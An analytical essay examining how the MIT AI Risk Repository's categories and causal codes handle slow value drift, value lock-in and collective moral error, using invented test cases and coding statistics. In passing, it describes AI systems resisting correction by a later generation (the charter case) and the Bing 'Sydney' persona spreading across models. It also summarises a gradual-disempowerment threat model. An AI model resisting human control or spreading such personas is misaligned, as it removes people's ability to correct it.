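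Suppose the residents of one town let an AI system manage their money, diaries and letters. It arranges regular visits to their elderly parents because they told it that these visits matter. The residents now make few decisions, but their values haven't changed. In another town, people consider an AI assistant's advice and decide for themselves, but over thirty years everyone's values drift and they stop visiting their parents. Subdomain 5.2 fits the first town much better than the second, even though only the second has had value drift.

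One could reply that autonomy requires both the power to decide and desires that are really one's own. Drift would then be a loss of autonomy even when nobody delegates anything. The longer description gives this view some support, since it mentions AI systems that shape a person's life in ways that don't match her "original aspirations and desires". This is the closest 5.2 comes to describing drift.

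However, failing to live the life you want is different from having your wants change. If a careers assistant steers a woman out of medicine and into sales, she may still wish she had become a doctor. In the assistants case, people stop wishing for what they have lost. For people born in year 15, assistants influenced their aspirations from the start, so it's unclear what would count as their original ones.

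Subdomain 5.2 is probably still the best available code for the assistants case. It fits the charter case better, because people lose control there. But it would fit just as well if the charter's values were correct, so it captures the lock-in without recording that the values are mistaken.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best argument for coding drift as 5.2 comes from a theory about how people might lose control of society without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for it in six steps:

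1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
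5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People eventually become unable to influence what happens, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

A government funded by taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs them to work and pay taxes. The argument fits subdomain 5.2 very well. Slattery and colleagues also describe organisations handing control to AI systems under competitive pressure, and in both accounts people lose their influence as a result.

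The theory's account of culture matters most for value drift. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and values as variants that compete to spread. In the past, ideas that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when that community failed. If AI systems create and spread much of the culture, harmful ideas may be able to survive without healthy human communities. Culture could also change faster than people can learn which new ideas are dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would be less able to steer culture and that "maladaptive cultural drift" might speed up.

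A small early example of a behaviour spreading between AI models began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes displayed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now fall into the same behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The pattern did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

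If drift happens in this way, loss of control causes it, so 5.2 is a reasonable code. But the assistants case is almost the reverse. Kulveit and colleagues fear systems that stop responding to what people want, whereas the companies in this case respond to their users' wishes every four months, and doing so causes the damage.

*Gradual Disempowerment* defines a system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and leaves open whether the system is "ethical or just". By this definition, the assistants are equally well aligned in year 1 and year 30. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them, but reply that researchers can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. This is reasonable, but it requires a standard of welfare that doesn't depend on current preferences, and subdomain 5.2 doesn't contain one.

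Kulveit and colleagues also point out that societies have revoked human rights and committed genocide while they still depended on human labour. Human participation limited how bad these societies could become, since those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed, but it did not give them good values.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the theory because scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection bears on how likely the scenarios are, but a coder following the as-presented rule would ignore it.

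The repository's source documents already include a version of the theory. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control that involves many agents and no single defining event. Slattery and colleagues list 5.2 among the five subdomains that Chin's risks cover, though their tables don't show which risk received the code. Chin's flowchart of the scenario follows the economic part of the theory, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to live. The flowchart doesn't include changes in what people value.

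### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely what subdomain 5.2 leaves out. The paper studies real conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where both lead authors worked at the time. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't reflect those values.

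They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment, which would distort her value judgement. Or she could understand the facts and know what she values, but submit a public comment the assistant wrote for her that misstates her position, which would distort her action.

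Only the last of these clearly involves handing over a task. Sharma and colleagues deny that disempowerment is just reduced agency, because people can act effectively on values they acquired through manipulation or pressure.

The main sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. It kept almost 90% of the conversations that it should have kept. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level, but this is a lenient test for a four-level scale.

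Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. They also looked for signs that it had actually done so, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for her.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
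| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but for a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. When value judgements were involved, users typically asked for a verdict, such as whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer.

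The absence of confirmed distortions of value judgement is weak evidence that they are rare, because the method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They evidently found some actual distortions of value judgement there, since they report approval rates for them.

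The same ratings bear on the assistants case, in which companies train on approval. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Selecting the model's highest-scoring answers didn't make disempowering ones much more or less common. People may therefore like advice that weakens their judgement, but it doesn't follow that current training makes assistants give more of it.

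A study of this kind would probably miss slow value drift because its headline rates exclude conversations rated "mild". These include conversations in which the assistant may subtly influence the user's values while the user keeps the final say. Most conversations in the assistants case would be mild at worst.

The method also compares people's judgements with their own values, and those values change during drift. In the invented survey from the discussion of feedback loops, the advice is always one point laxer than users' standards. A researcher who repeated the study every year would keep finding a one-point gap while the standards fell by 45 points. Sharma and colleagues note that small effects can compound, as when people "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades, but single conversations can't show this.

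The governments in the settled-question case would pass all three tests. Their factual beliefs are accurate, their value judgements are sincerely their own, and their spending follows from those judgements. They are not disempowered even on this broader definition, although their value judgements are wrong. Widening 5.2 to cover people whose values are not their own would therefore help with coding value drift but not collective philosophical error.

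### When a society agrees on the facts

The short definition of 3.2 combines four conditions: AI systems generate misinformation, they personalise it heavily, people see only what matches their existing beliefs, and society loses its shared sense of reality. These conditions are expected to weaken social cohesion and make politics less effective.

The longer description is less strict and covers the effects of personalisation more generally, including "filter bubbles" of news and opinions that need not be false. Slattery and colleagues worry that groups will develop very different ideas of what is "true or important". People might also stop trusting institutions and become unable to constructively discuss problems such as climate change.

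The settled-question case meets none of the four conditions. Nobody spreads anything false, everyone can follow the same debate, and the public trusts the experts. Someone who used subdomain 3.2 as a checklist for a healthy information ecosystem would find nothing wrong with this society, because the subdomain covers the danger of losing consensus, not the danger of a mistaken one.

The assistants case doesn't fit either, because the advice is truthful and the whole population drifts the same way. Suppose instead that the companies retrained a separate assistant for each social group, and the groups' values drifted in different directions. After thirty years, neighbours would agree on the facts but disagree completely about what they owe each other. The longer description of 3.2 would fit this version well because it includes the words "or important", but the short definition still wouldn't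 fit, because there is no misinformation.

A damaged information ecosystem could also help cause a collective philosophical error. Suppose only a tenth of the population starts out worried about possible future people. Personalised feeds send the best arguments for this concern only to that tenth, because everyone else would scroll past them. The experts use the same feeds, see no objections to the majority view, and conclude that there are no good ones. Every article anyone reads is accurate, but most people never see the argument that would have changed their minds. A coder could defend assigning 3.2 to a document that described this.

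The code would then record the cause of the error but not its content. The same feeds would have protected a true belief if the majority had started with the correct view. The same error can also arise without the feeds, as in the original settled-question case, where the society reaches it through honest and open debate. Repairing the feeds might not remove the error, because governments have already built it into their spending rules and few people reopen a question they consider settled.

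Coders have a good reason to use 3.2 when bad information causes an error, because it records the cause, which is what people can prevent. That doesn't help a coder whose document describes an error with no such cause.

### Other subdomains a coder might choose

Seven other subdomains have something in common with at least one of the test cases.

| Subdomain | Why a coder might choose it | Why it fits poorly |
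|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI advisers help to maintain a false belief | The belief is about values, and the advisers' factual claims are true |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | People trust AI advice too much, and their social ties weaken | It concerns trust beyond what a system can do, or emotional dependence on it |
| 6.1 Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | A small group's priorities may shape systems that everyone uses | The charter's authors consult widely and don't seek power or wealth for themselves |
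| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI may make culture more uniform | It mainly concerns creative work and the people who live by it |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | It includes conflict with "ethical standards" | The AI systems in the test cases pursue goals that people gave them |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | It mentions failures in moral reasoning | The systems do what their makers intended |
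| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | It covers mistakes about who deserves moral consideration | It applies only when the victims are AI systems |

Subdomain 3.1 once came closer to covering the settled-question case. The DeepMind classification that the MIT team started from included, as a special case of misinformation, a language model presenting a majority view as true and minority views as false. The AI advisers in the settled-question case might well do this.

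However, the fault in that special case is false certainty. It would cover a model that stated a correct majority view too confidently, but not an adviser who said that most experts were wrong and gave their reasons fairly. The team also left this special case out of its final description of 3.1.

The "ethical standards" in 7.1 could cover all three test cases, because an AI system that acts on mistaken values violates the correct ones. But coders would have to decide whose ethical standards count, and the society in the settled-question case sees no violation. The longer description of 7.1 is also mostly about systems that deceive people and seek power, so an obedient assistant would fit poorly there.

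The charter case is a stronger candidate for 7.1. The longer description includes systems that resist human attempts to control them, and the charter's systems resist control by the generation that finds the mistake. They resist because their designers wanted them to, so the goal isn't really their own. But a coder whose document focused on the later conflict could choose 7.1 as easily as 5.2.

The description of 7.3 says more about morality than its title suggests. Slattery and colleagues include systems that can't reason about moral issues as well as people can, and systems whose moral reasoning is "obsolete or divergent". Their example is a hospital system that schedules patients efficiently but unjustly. The first criterion doesn't cover the settled-question case, because the advisers reason as well as the experts they learned from, who were wrong. "Obsolete" fits the charter case, since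 after year 40 the systems still apply a view of animals that people have abandoned. But the subdomain is for systems that fail in their intended purpose, and applying that view is part of what the coalition built them to do.

### Errors about AI and errors about future people

The subdomain AI welfare and rights (7.5) shows how much the code depends on what a mistake is about. Slattery and colleagues describe the danger that people will, deliberately or by accident, treat AI systems that can feel pleasure and pain as non-sentient. A society that sincerely made this mistake and acted on it would be committing a collective philosophical error. No other subdomain's description mentions such an error so directly.

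Suppose the experts in the settled-question case had debated AI systems instead of future people. After years of honest argument, they wrongly conclude that no AI system can suffer. Governments write this view into law, AI advisers trained on the experts' work agree with it, and companies run billions of systems that are in pain. The reasoning goes wrong and the AI advisers prolong the mistake just as they did in the original case. A coder would readily choose 7.5 here, but no subdomain matches when the victims are future people, so the coder has to choose among poor fits.

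This difference is partly reasonable, because a list of AI risks has a stronger reason to include a case where AI systems are the victims than one where they are only advisers. But the repository defines AI risk very broadly, and a mistake that AI advisers help prolong is "associated with" AI under that definition. Governance failure (6.5) doesn't cover this case either, because it concerns poor oversight of AI, and the governments here make a moral mistake about something other than AI.

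The team has been willing to include moral failures by people. It added AI welfare after finding that its draft had no category for the topic, reasoning that safety could include protecting AI systems from humans as well as humans from AI. It could similarly add moral errors that AI systems help to entrench, if enough of its source documents described them.

The victims in the charter case are animals, which have no subdomain of their own. The repository includes Coghlan and Parker's *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), which Slattery and colleagues code only as environmental harm (6.6). A document focused on the charter's effects on animals might receive the same code. But the published definition of 6.6 covers energy, materials and emissions, so a user would hardly expect to find a mistaken theory of moral status there.

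### One subdomain for each risk

The table lists the codes a careful coder could defend, including those for the variant of the settled-question case in which the experts are wrong about AI systems.

| Case | Most natural subdomain | Other defensible choices | What the natural code leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 5.2 | 5.1 or 7.1 | People keep making their own decisions while their values change |
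| Settled-question | None, though 5.1 is perhaps the least bad | 3.1 or 7.3, or 3.2 if filter bubbles helped to cause the error | The wrong answer about future people |
| Settled-question, about AI systems | 7.5 | None as good | The AI advisers' part in prolonging the error |
| Charter | 5.2 or 7.1 | 6.1, 6.6 or 7.3 | The values are mistaken |

Subdomain 5.1 could fit the settled-question case because people give the advisers' agreement more weight than it deserves. But this excess trust is only a small part of the failure, since the experts made their mistake first.

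The coder can't record several partial fits, because each risk gets only its most relevant subdomain. Suppose ten documents describe the assistants case in slightly different ways, and coders put four of them under 5.2, three under 5.1, two under 7.1 and one under 3.2. Someone who looked only at 5.2 would find four entries and might think that few people share the concern. The codes wouldn't show that all ten documents describe the same problem.

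The Domain Taxonomy covers both hazards and harms, and the rules don't specify which should decide the code. In the case about assistants, the hazard is that people rely on pleasant advice, which suggests 5.1. The harm is that they lose values they would have wanted to keep, which is closer to 5.2. Two coders could follow the published rules carefully and still disagree, so the problem is ambiguity in the rules as well as misclassification.

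Giving each risk a single code makes sense because it is quick and counts every risk once in the totals. The team extracts a document's categories and subcategories as separate entries, so a document that lists overreliance and changing values separately can receive a code for each. But many general lists of AI risks would give slow value drift a paragraph at most, and a coder would probably treat that paragraph as one risk.

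Allowing a secondary subdomain would make the ten documents on the assistants case easier to find together. It would help less with the settled-question case, because coding that case under both 5.1 and 7.3 would suggest that people trusted incompetent advisers, when the advisers were as competent as the experts and shared their mistake.

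## How the repository's own entries were coded

In the MIT repository, the subdomains whose names best suit slow value drift and collective philosophical error are loss of human agency (5.2) and a polluted information ecosystem (3.2). The codes the team gave to entries in these subdomains show how the categories work on real documents. Slattery and colleagues report the codes as percentages in the supplement to their 2026 paper. The table compares the two subdomains with fraud and targeted manipulation (4.3) and AI systems that pursue their own goals (7.1), where it is usually obvious who or what is responsible.

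| | 5.2 Lost agency | 3.2 Information ecosystem | 4.3 Fraud | 7.1 Misaligned AI | All coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of risks | 3% | 1% | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| Share of documents | 34% | 16% | 37% | 49% | |
| Entity: Human | 26% | 23% | 81% | 8% | 38% |
| Entity: AI | 24% | 36% | 6% | 74% | 42% |
| Entity: Other | 50% | 41% | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| Intent: Intentional | 13% | 5% | 82% | 52% | 35% |
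| Intent: Unintentional | 39% | 36% | 1% | 14% | 35% |
| Intent: Other | 48% | 59% | 17% | 34% | 30% |
| Other for both Entity and Intent | 35% | 41% | 8% | 14% | 12–14% |
| Timing: Pre-deployment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| Timing: Post-deployment | 67% | 77% | 94% | 33% | 62% |
| Timing: Other | 33% | 23% | 6% | 48% | 25% |

Coders chose Other as the entity for half of the entries in 5.2 and 41% of those in 3.2. These are the two highest shares among the 24 subdomains, followed by overreliance (5.1) with 32%. In fraud (4.3), by contrast, coders marked 77% of the entries as both Human and Intentional, so most of the source documents evidently describe people deliberately cheating others.

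Slattery and colleagues suggest two explanations for mixed codes like those in 5.2. Writers on AI risk may disagree about what causes the harm, or the harm may be more complex than others. Another possibility is that many of the documents are vague.

The Entity and Intent codes together give some evidence about which explanation is right. In 3.2, every entry coded Other for Entity is also coded Other for Intent. A document that carefully explained how users and AI systems influence each other would probably mention whether anyone expected the result, so vagueness seems the more likely explanation here. This evidence is weak, because Other under Intent also covers risks that could arise either on purpose or by accident. In 5.2, about a quarter of the entries coded Other for Entity are coded Unintentional for Intent. Any existing entries that describe something like the feedback loop in the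 assistants case are probably among these.

The Unintentional entries in 5.2, like honest documents about the assistants case, are spread across all three Entity codes. Of the subdomain, 15% is coded Human and Unintentional, 11% AI and Unintentional, and 13% Other and Unintentional. Authors may be describing similar processes and blaming different parties, or they may be describing different processes. The percentages don't show which.

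### Measuring how mixed the attributions are

Entropy, a measure from information theory, summarises this spread in a single number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of entries at each level of Entity. If all the entries had the same level, $H$ would be 0 bits. If the three levels were equally common, it would reach its maximum of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. For 5.2, the calculation is

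$$H = 0.26 \times 1.94 + 0.24 \times 2.06 + 0.50 \times 1.00 \approx 1.50.$$

The same calculation gives about 1.55 bits for 3.2, 1.06 for 7.1 and 0.87 for 4.3. Someone guessing the entity of a random entry on fraud (4.3) would be right four times out of five by choosing "Human". For an entry in 3.2, the best guess is "Other", which would be wrong more than half the time.

Subdomain 3.2 has the highest entropy of all the subdomains. The entropy of 5.2 is less remarkable, since overreliance (5.1), inequality (6.2) and environmental harm (6.6) are about as mixed and the whole database has an entropy of 1.52. Subdomain 5.2 differs in its high proportion of Other codes.

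Entropy can't show this, because it treats Other the same as every other level. If coders had given every entry in 5.2 that code, $H$ would be 0, even though nobody could tell what caused any of the risks. It therefore helps to look separately at the entries coded as caused by either people or AI systems. In 5.2, 52% of these are attributed to people and 48% to AI systems. For fraud, 93% are attributed to people.

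Entropy measures how much the sources vary in attributing a risk, as the coders recorded it, so a high value does not mean that the coders made mistakes. If half the documents on a subject attribute the risk to people and half to AI, perfectly accurate coders will produce an entropy of 1 bit. Low entropy does not show accuracy either, because a careless coder who chose AI every time would produce an entropy of 0.

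### How few entries there are

Slattery and colleagues don't give the number of entries in each subdomain, but it can be calculated for these two from the percentages they report. Five combinations of Entity and Intent occur in 3.2, with shares of 5%, 18%, 18%, 18% and 41%. The subdomain holds about 1% of the 1,506 risks that the team coded by domain, so allowing for rounding, it has at most 22 entries. That is also the smallest total that produces those five percentages, with one, four, four, four and nine entries. By the same reasoning, 5.2 has 46 entries.

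Each entry in 3.2 thus accounts for about 4.5 percentage points. If a different coder had chosen Human or AI for three of the nine entries whose entity was coded Other, the share would fall from 41% to 27%, and the subdomain would drop from second place to sixth. The result for 5.2 is less sensitive to individual coding decisions, because coders would have to change nine of its 23 Other entries to bring its share below that of overreliance.

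The entries aren't independent either. The 22 entries in subdomain 3.2 come from 12 documents, and the 46 in 5.2 come from 25. Ten documents supply entries to both, so an author who tends to write vaguely about causes can affect the figures for both subdomains.

Long lists also count for more than short ones, because the percentages are shares of entries. A document that divides one worry into ten subcategories has ten times as much influence on them as one that gives it a single heading. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the nine documents added in April 2025 brought about 600 categories of risk, or roughly 67 per document, compared with 18 per document in the first version. These figures are rough, and together with those for the other updates they add up to slightly more than the database holds, but about a third of the entries seem to come from those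 nine documents.

### Where value lock-in went

The supplement lists the subdomains each document covers, but not the code for each entry. Those codes are in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database. For a document with only a few risks, the list of subdomains is enough to work out the most likely codes.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, is the most useful example. It names eight hazards, three of which bear on the test cases: value lock-in; "eroded epistemics", in which people lose the ability to reason well together; and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines and can no longer govern themselves. The supplement places the paper's risks in just six subdomains: 3.2, 4.2, 5.2, 6.1, 7.1 and 7.2.

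| Hazard | Most likely subdomain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eroded epistemics | 3.2 | It is the only one of the six about the information ecosystem |
| Enfeeblement | 5.2 | The short definition mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" |
| Weaponization | 4.2 | It is the subdomain for weapons and mass harm |
| Value lock-in | 6.1 | The paper connects lock-in with small groups gaining great power |
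| Four others, including deception and power-seeking | 7.1 or 7.2 | They concern the goals and abilities of AI systems |

Value lock-in was very probably coded as power centralisation (6.1). Otherwise, one of the other seven hazards would have to account for the paper's entry in 6.1. The only plausible candidate is power-seeking, but this hazard concerns AI systems that acquire power for themselves, which fits 7.1 much better. Slattery and colleagues also cite the paper in their longer description of 6.1, where they explain that a few companies or governments could monopolise the most powerful systems. The coding of value lock-in is still inferred from the codes of the whole document, and only the entry's own row in the spreadsheet can confirm it.

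6.1 is a fair code for this paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about regimes that use AI to force narrow values on everyone else, and under the as-presented rule the coder should follow their emphasis. But the description of 6.1 covers who holds power and who benefits, and doesn't mention values becoming permanent, so it would fit badly if a broad and well-meaning group locked values in.

That happens in the charter case. The descriptions of 5.2 and 7.1 suit the case best, but the existing entries would give a coder some reason to put it under 6.1. Its natural causal codes are Human and Intentional, a combination that accounts for 35% of the entries in 6.1, 7% in 5.2 and 1% in 7.1. A coder looking for precedents would find deliberate human decisions mostly under concentrated power. The natural timing code, Pre-deployment, has hardly any precedent in 6.1 (4%) and none in 5.2.

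### Four other documents

Four other sources cover related topics. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) lists values in its subtitle among five areas AI could change. Matthijs Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) reviews the literature on how societies could manage the most capable systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, is about the same kind of product as the assistants case. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (dated 2025 in the repository) is by Risto Uuk and colleagues; Uuk also co-authored the repository.

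These documents and the one by Hendrycks and Mazeika all have entries in 3.2, 4.2, 5.2, 6.1 and 7.1. The table adds the rest.

| Document | Further subdomains | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Mazeika | 7.2 | 6 |
| Maas | 6.4, 6.5, 7.2 | 8 |
| Clarke and Whittlestone | 4.1, 6.2, 6.4, 6.5 | 9 |
| Gabriel and colleagues | 1.2, 2.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 4.3, 5.1, 6.2, 6.5, 7.2, 7.3 | 16 |
| Uuk and colleagues | 1.1, 2.2, 4.1, 5.1, 6.2, 6.4, 6.5, 6.6, 7.2, 7.3, 7.4, 7.5, 7.6 | 18 |

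The most informative source is the survey by Clarke and Whittlestone, which treats changes in values separately from changes in power and in how people form beliefs. None of the nine subdomains is about what people value, so any entry the team took from the survey's part on values must be under a heading such as lost agency or concentrated power, unless the team left it uncoded.

The document on AI assistants covers too many subdomains for the same method to work. But Slattery and colleagues cite it, with two other documents, for the remark in subdomain 5.2 about people's original aspirations, which comes close to describing slow value drift. So at least one document about assistants seems to have raised a related concern, which the team seems to have treated as a loss of agency.

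The causal codes of individual entries are harder to recover. Each of the five documents has entries at all nine causal levels, so a document's list of levels doesn't narrow down the Entity, Intent or Timing of any one risk.

### Which documents the team left out

The percentages also depend on which documents the team included. Its rules excluding documents on a single category of risk and documents on the sources of risk matter a great deal. The team added both rules after registering its protocol in April 2024, to keep only the most relevant documents.

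The most detailed accounts of how people and AI systems change each other are in specialised work. The papers on gradual disempowerment, on lock-in through feedback loops and on disempowering conversations with Claude each cover one kind of risk, so the team would presumably exclude all three. The remaining general lists often give this mutual change only a paragraph or two. A short paragraph is less likely to explain who causes what, and more likely to be coded as Other.

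This weakens the team's defence that existing taxonomies rarely explain interactions between people and AI systems. That may well be true of taxonomies, but it doesn't show that researchers have neglected the subject, because the review left out the kind of paper in which they study it.

The search terms had a similar effect. A document appeared in the results only if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for artificial intelligence, one of "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". A philosopher writing about AI and moral progress may use none of the words in the last two groups. Philosophers also often publish in edited books, and the team excluded book chapters because its pilot searches suggested that they would add many results but few relevant ones. It also excluded documents in languages other than English because it lacked the resources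 to find and translate them.

Dai and Kokotajlo's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* is a good test of these criteria. It is a general list of AI risks that includes both value lock-in and metaethical error, but it is not among the 74 documents. As an online forum post, it would not have appeared in Scopus or on the preprint servers. An expert could have recommended it, but a reviewer might still have excluded it because it lists sources of risk.

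The team has added 31 documents since the first version, out of 122 it considered, and all 31 came from recommendations. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), anyone can suggest a document through a public form, and the team records every inclusion and exclusion in the spreadsheet. Critics could therefore suggest a general list of AI risks that has a clear entry on collective philosophical error. If the team included the list, a coder would have to find a place for that entry.

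### Risks too vague to code

The team assigned causal codes to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks it extracted from the included documents. It set aside 136 because the source gave too little information to assess Entity, Intent or Timing, and discarded 87 because they did not fit its definition of risk. Some descriptions were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

This probably affects slow, society-wide failures more than others. An author can describe a data leak precisely in one sentence, but a one-sentence warning that AI may erode a society's values is bound to sound vague. The supplement doesn't break the uncoded risks down by subject, so there is no direct evidence of such a bias. But there are enough uncoded risks to matter, since the 245 without causal codes are more than three times as many as the entries in 5.2 and 3.2 combined.

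The line between an uncodable risk and one coded as Other is also unclear. The 2026 definition of Other covers risks whose cause the source doesn't specify, yet the team set risks aside for giving too little information about causes. A coder could apparently treat a very brief entry either way, and that choice affects the share of risks coded as Other. If the team had coded all 136 set-aside risks as Other under Entity, that level's share of the database would have risen from 20% to about 27%.

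### One coder for each risk

Slattery and colleagues report two rates of agreement, both for decisions about whether a document belonged in the review. Before screening titles and abstracts, two authors independently judged the same 23 articles and agreed on 21 of them (91%). Later they both checked a tenth of the full texts and agreed on every one. Neither exercise tested whether two people would give the same risk the same code.

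The 91% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, even as a measure of screening. The two authors drew the 23 articles at random from search results that contained very few relevant documents. Fewer than 2% of the articles they went on to screen reached full-text review. Two people who rejected every article without reading it would have agreed on all 23 and probably been right about nearly all of them.

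There is no comparable figure for the coding itself. Three authors did the coding, but only one of them coded each risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the same author has both extracted and coded the risks in each document since the second version. This applies to more than half of the current entries. One person therefore decides how many risks a paragraph contains, which words describe each one and which codes it receives, so a mistake in extraction carries through to the coding.

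The team calibrated its extractors on sample articles and discussed conflicts in regular meetings, which should have removed many careless errors. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that extracting and coding in duplicate would have reduced the risk of bias, and that they have not tested the categories with coders from outside the team. Such a test matters because the team's coders helped write the categories and know what they meant by "key decisions" or "an expected outcome", while outside coders would have only the published wording.

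Careful individual coding may be good enough for fraud, where most documents describe a person who deceives another for gain, but the entries in 5.2 leave much more to judgement. If a document says only that "AI may reduce human autonomy", one coder might choose AI because the sentence names AI as the cause, while another might choose Other because it doesn't make clear whether an AI system takes control or people give it away. If ten of the 46 entries were like this, two careful coders could differ by 22 percentage points on the share of Other in the subdomain.

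## Effects of miscoding, and other coding schemes

Doubtful codes can do harm because people rely on them. Researchers use the MIT codes to search the database, count incidents and compare laws, and Slattery and colleagues recommend them to regulators, auditors and product designers. Miscoding has already spoiled one published finding about AI laws. Most of its other effects are still hypothetical, since there is apparently no published case of a regulator or company making a bad decision because of a code.

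### Searching the database

Suppose a researcher is looking for unexpected losses of human agency. The percentages for subdomain 5.2 imply that about 18 entries are coded Unintentional, and that the Entity code is Human for seven of them, AI for five and Other for six. If she thinks of slow value drift as something people do to themselves and filters for Human, she misses 11 of the 18. She would do better to ignore Entity and read all 18 quotations.

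A single code can also leave out part of what a passage is about. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes entries from the repository, shows one from 5.2 about organisations that already use misaligned AI systems, including recommendation algorithms that lead people to more extremist content. The entry is also about people who keep handing over control because the systems are effective or cheap. Its codes are Human, Unintentional and, for Timing, Other. These are reasonable for an entry about people handing over control, but a researcher who filtered for harms caused by AI systems would miss the example of recommendation algorithms.

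The coding also loses some information that no search of the repository can recover. In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them. One of their types is diffusion of responsibility, in which so many people build or use a technology that nobody is uniquely accountable for the harm. Slattery and colleagues list the causal codes they found in each document, and for *TASRA* they list Human and AI but not Other. The coders must therefore have put diffuse responsibility under Human or AI, or left it uncoded. Human is defensible, since the people involved are human, but it doesn't record that nobody is uniquely accountable, which is the distinction Critch and Russell were drawing.

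### Remedies and checklists

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. This leaves about a fifth of the risks without a remedy, including any that coders put under Other because people and AI systems cause them together.

The suggestion also works badly for the test cases that do have a definite code. The settled-question case is most naturally coded Human, so the officials who neglect future people would get more training. But they are already competent, and the experts who made the mistake would probably write the course. The charter case is also coded Human, but training a later generation wouldn't let it change the systems. A technical standard requiring every long-lived system to have a safe way of changing its values would help much more, but the Human code suggests training instead.

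Slattery and colleagues offer this as an example of how regulators might use the codes, and they say elsewhere that many "AI risks" need human intervention during design, development or governance. A regulator who read the whole paper would probably not follow the codes mechanically.

They also recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and suggest that organisations could show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A company in the assistants case could complete this checklist honestly and pass, because its advice is truthful (3.1), its users make their own decisions (5.2) and its systems obey them (7.1). No item would prompt the company to consider how thirty years of such advice might affect people's values.

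If a coding scheme has no category for a risk, its results can't show that the literature neglects that risk. Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare in only 3% of their documents and multi-agent risks in 7%, and concluded that both deserve more attention. They could calculate these figures only because both topics have a subdomain. Collective philosophical error has no subdomain and therefore no percentage, so nobody reading the results would notice that it is missing.

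### Why slow changes are missing from incident records

The automatically assigned MIT codes in the AI Incident Database, whose reports come mostly from the news, have a very different distribution from those in the repository:

| Code | Risks in the repository | Incidents in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: Human | 38% | 28% |
| Entity: AI | 42% | 71% |
| Entity: Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent: Intentional | 35% | 42% |
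| Intent: Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Intent: Other | 30% | 1% |

Other almost disappears, perhaps because news reports usually name somebody who did something, or because the program is biased toward definite answers. The subdomains most relevant to the test cases are nearly empty. Of the 109 incidents in the misinformation domain, 105 are in 3.1 and four are in the polluted information ecosystem (3.2). Domains 5 and 6 together hold only about 40 of the 988 incidents, and 5.2 is one of their eight subdomains.

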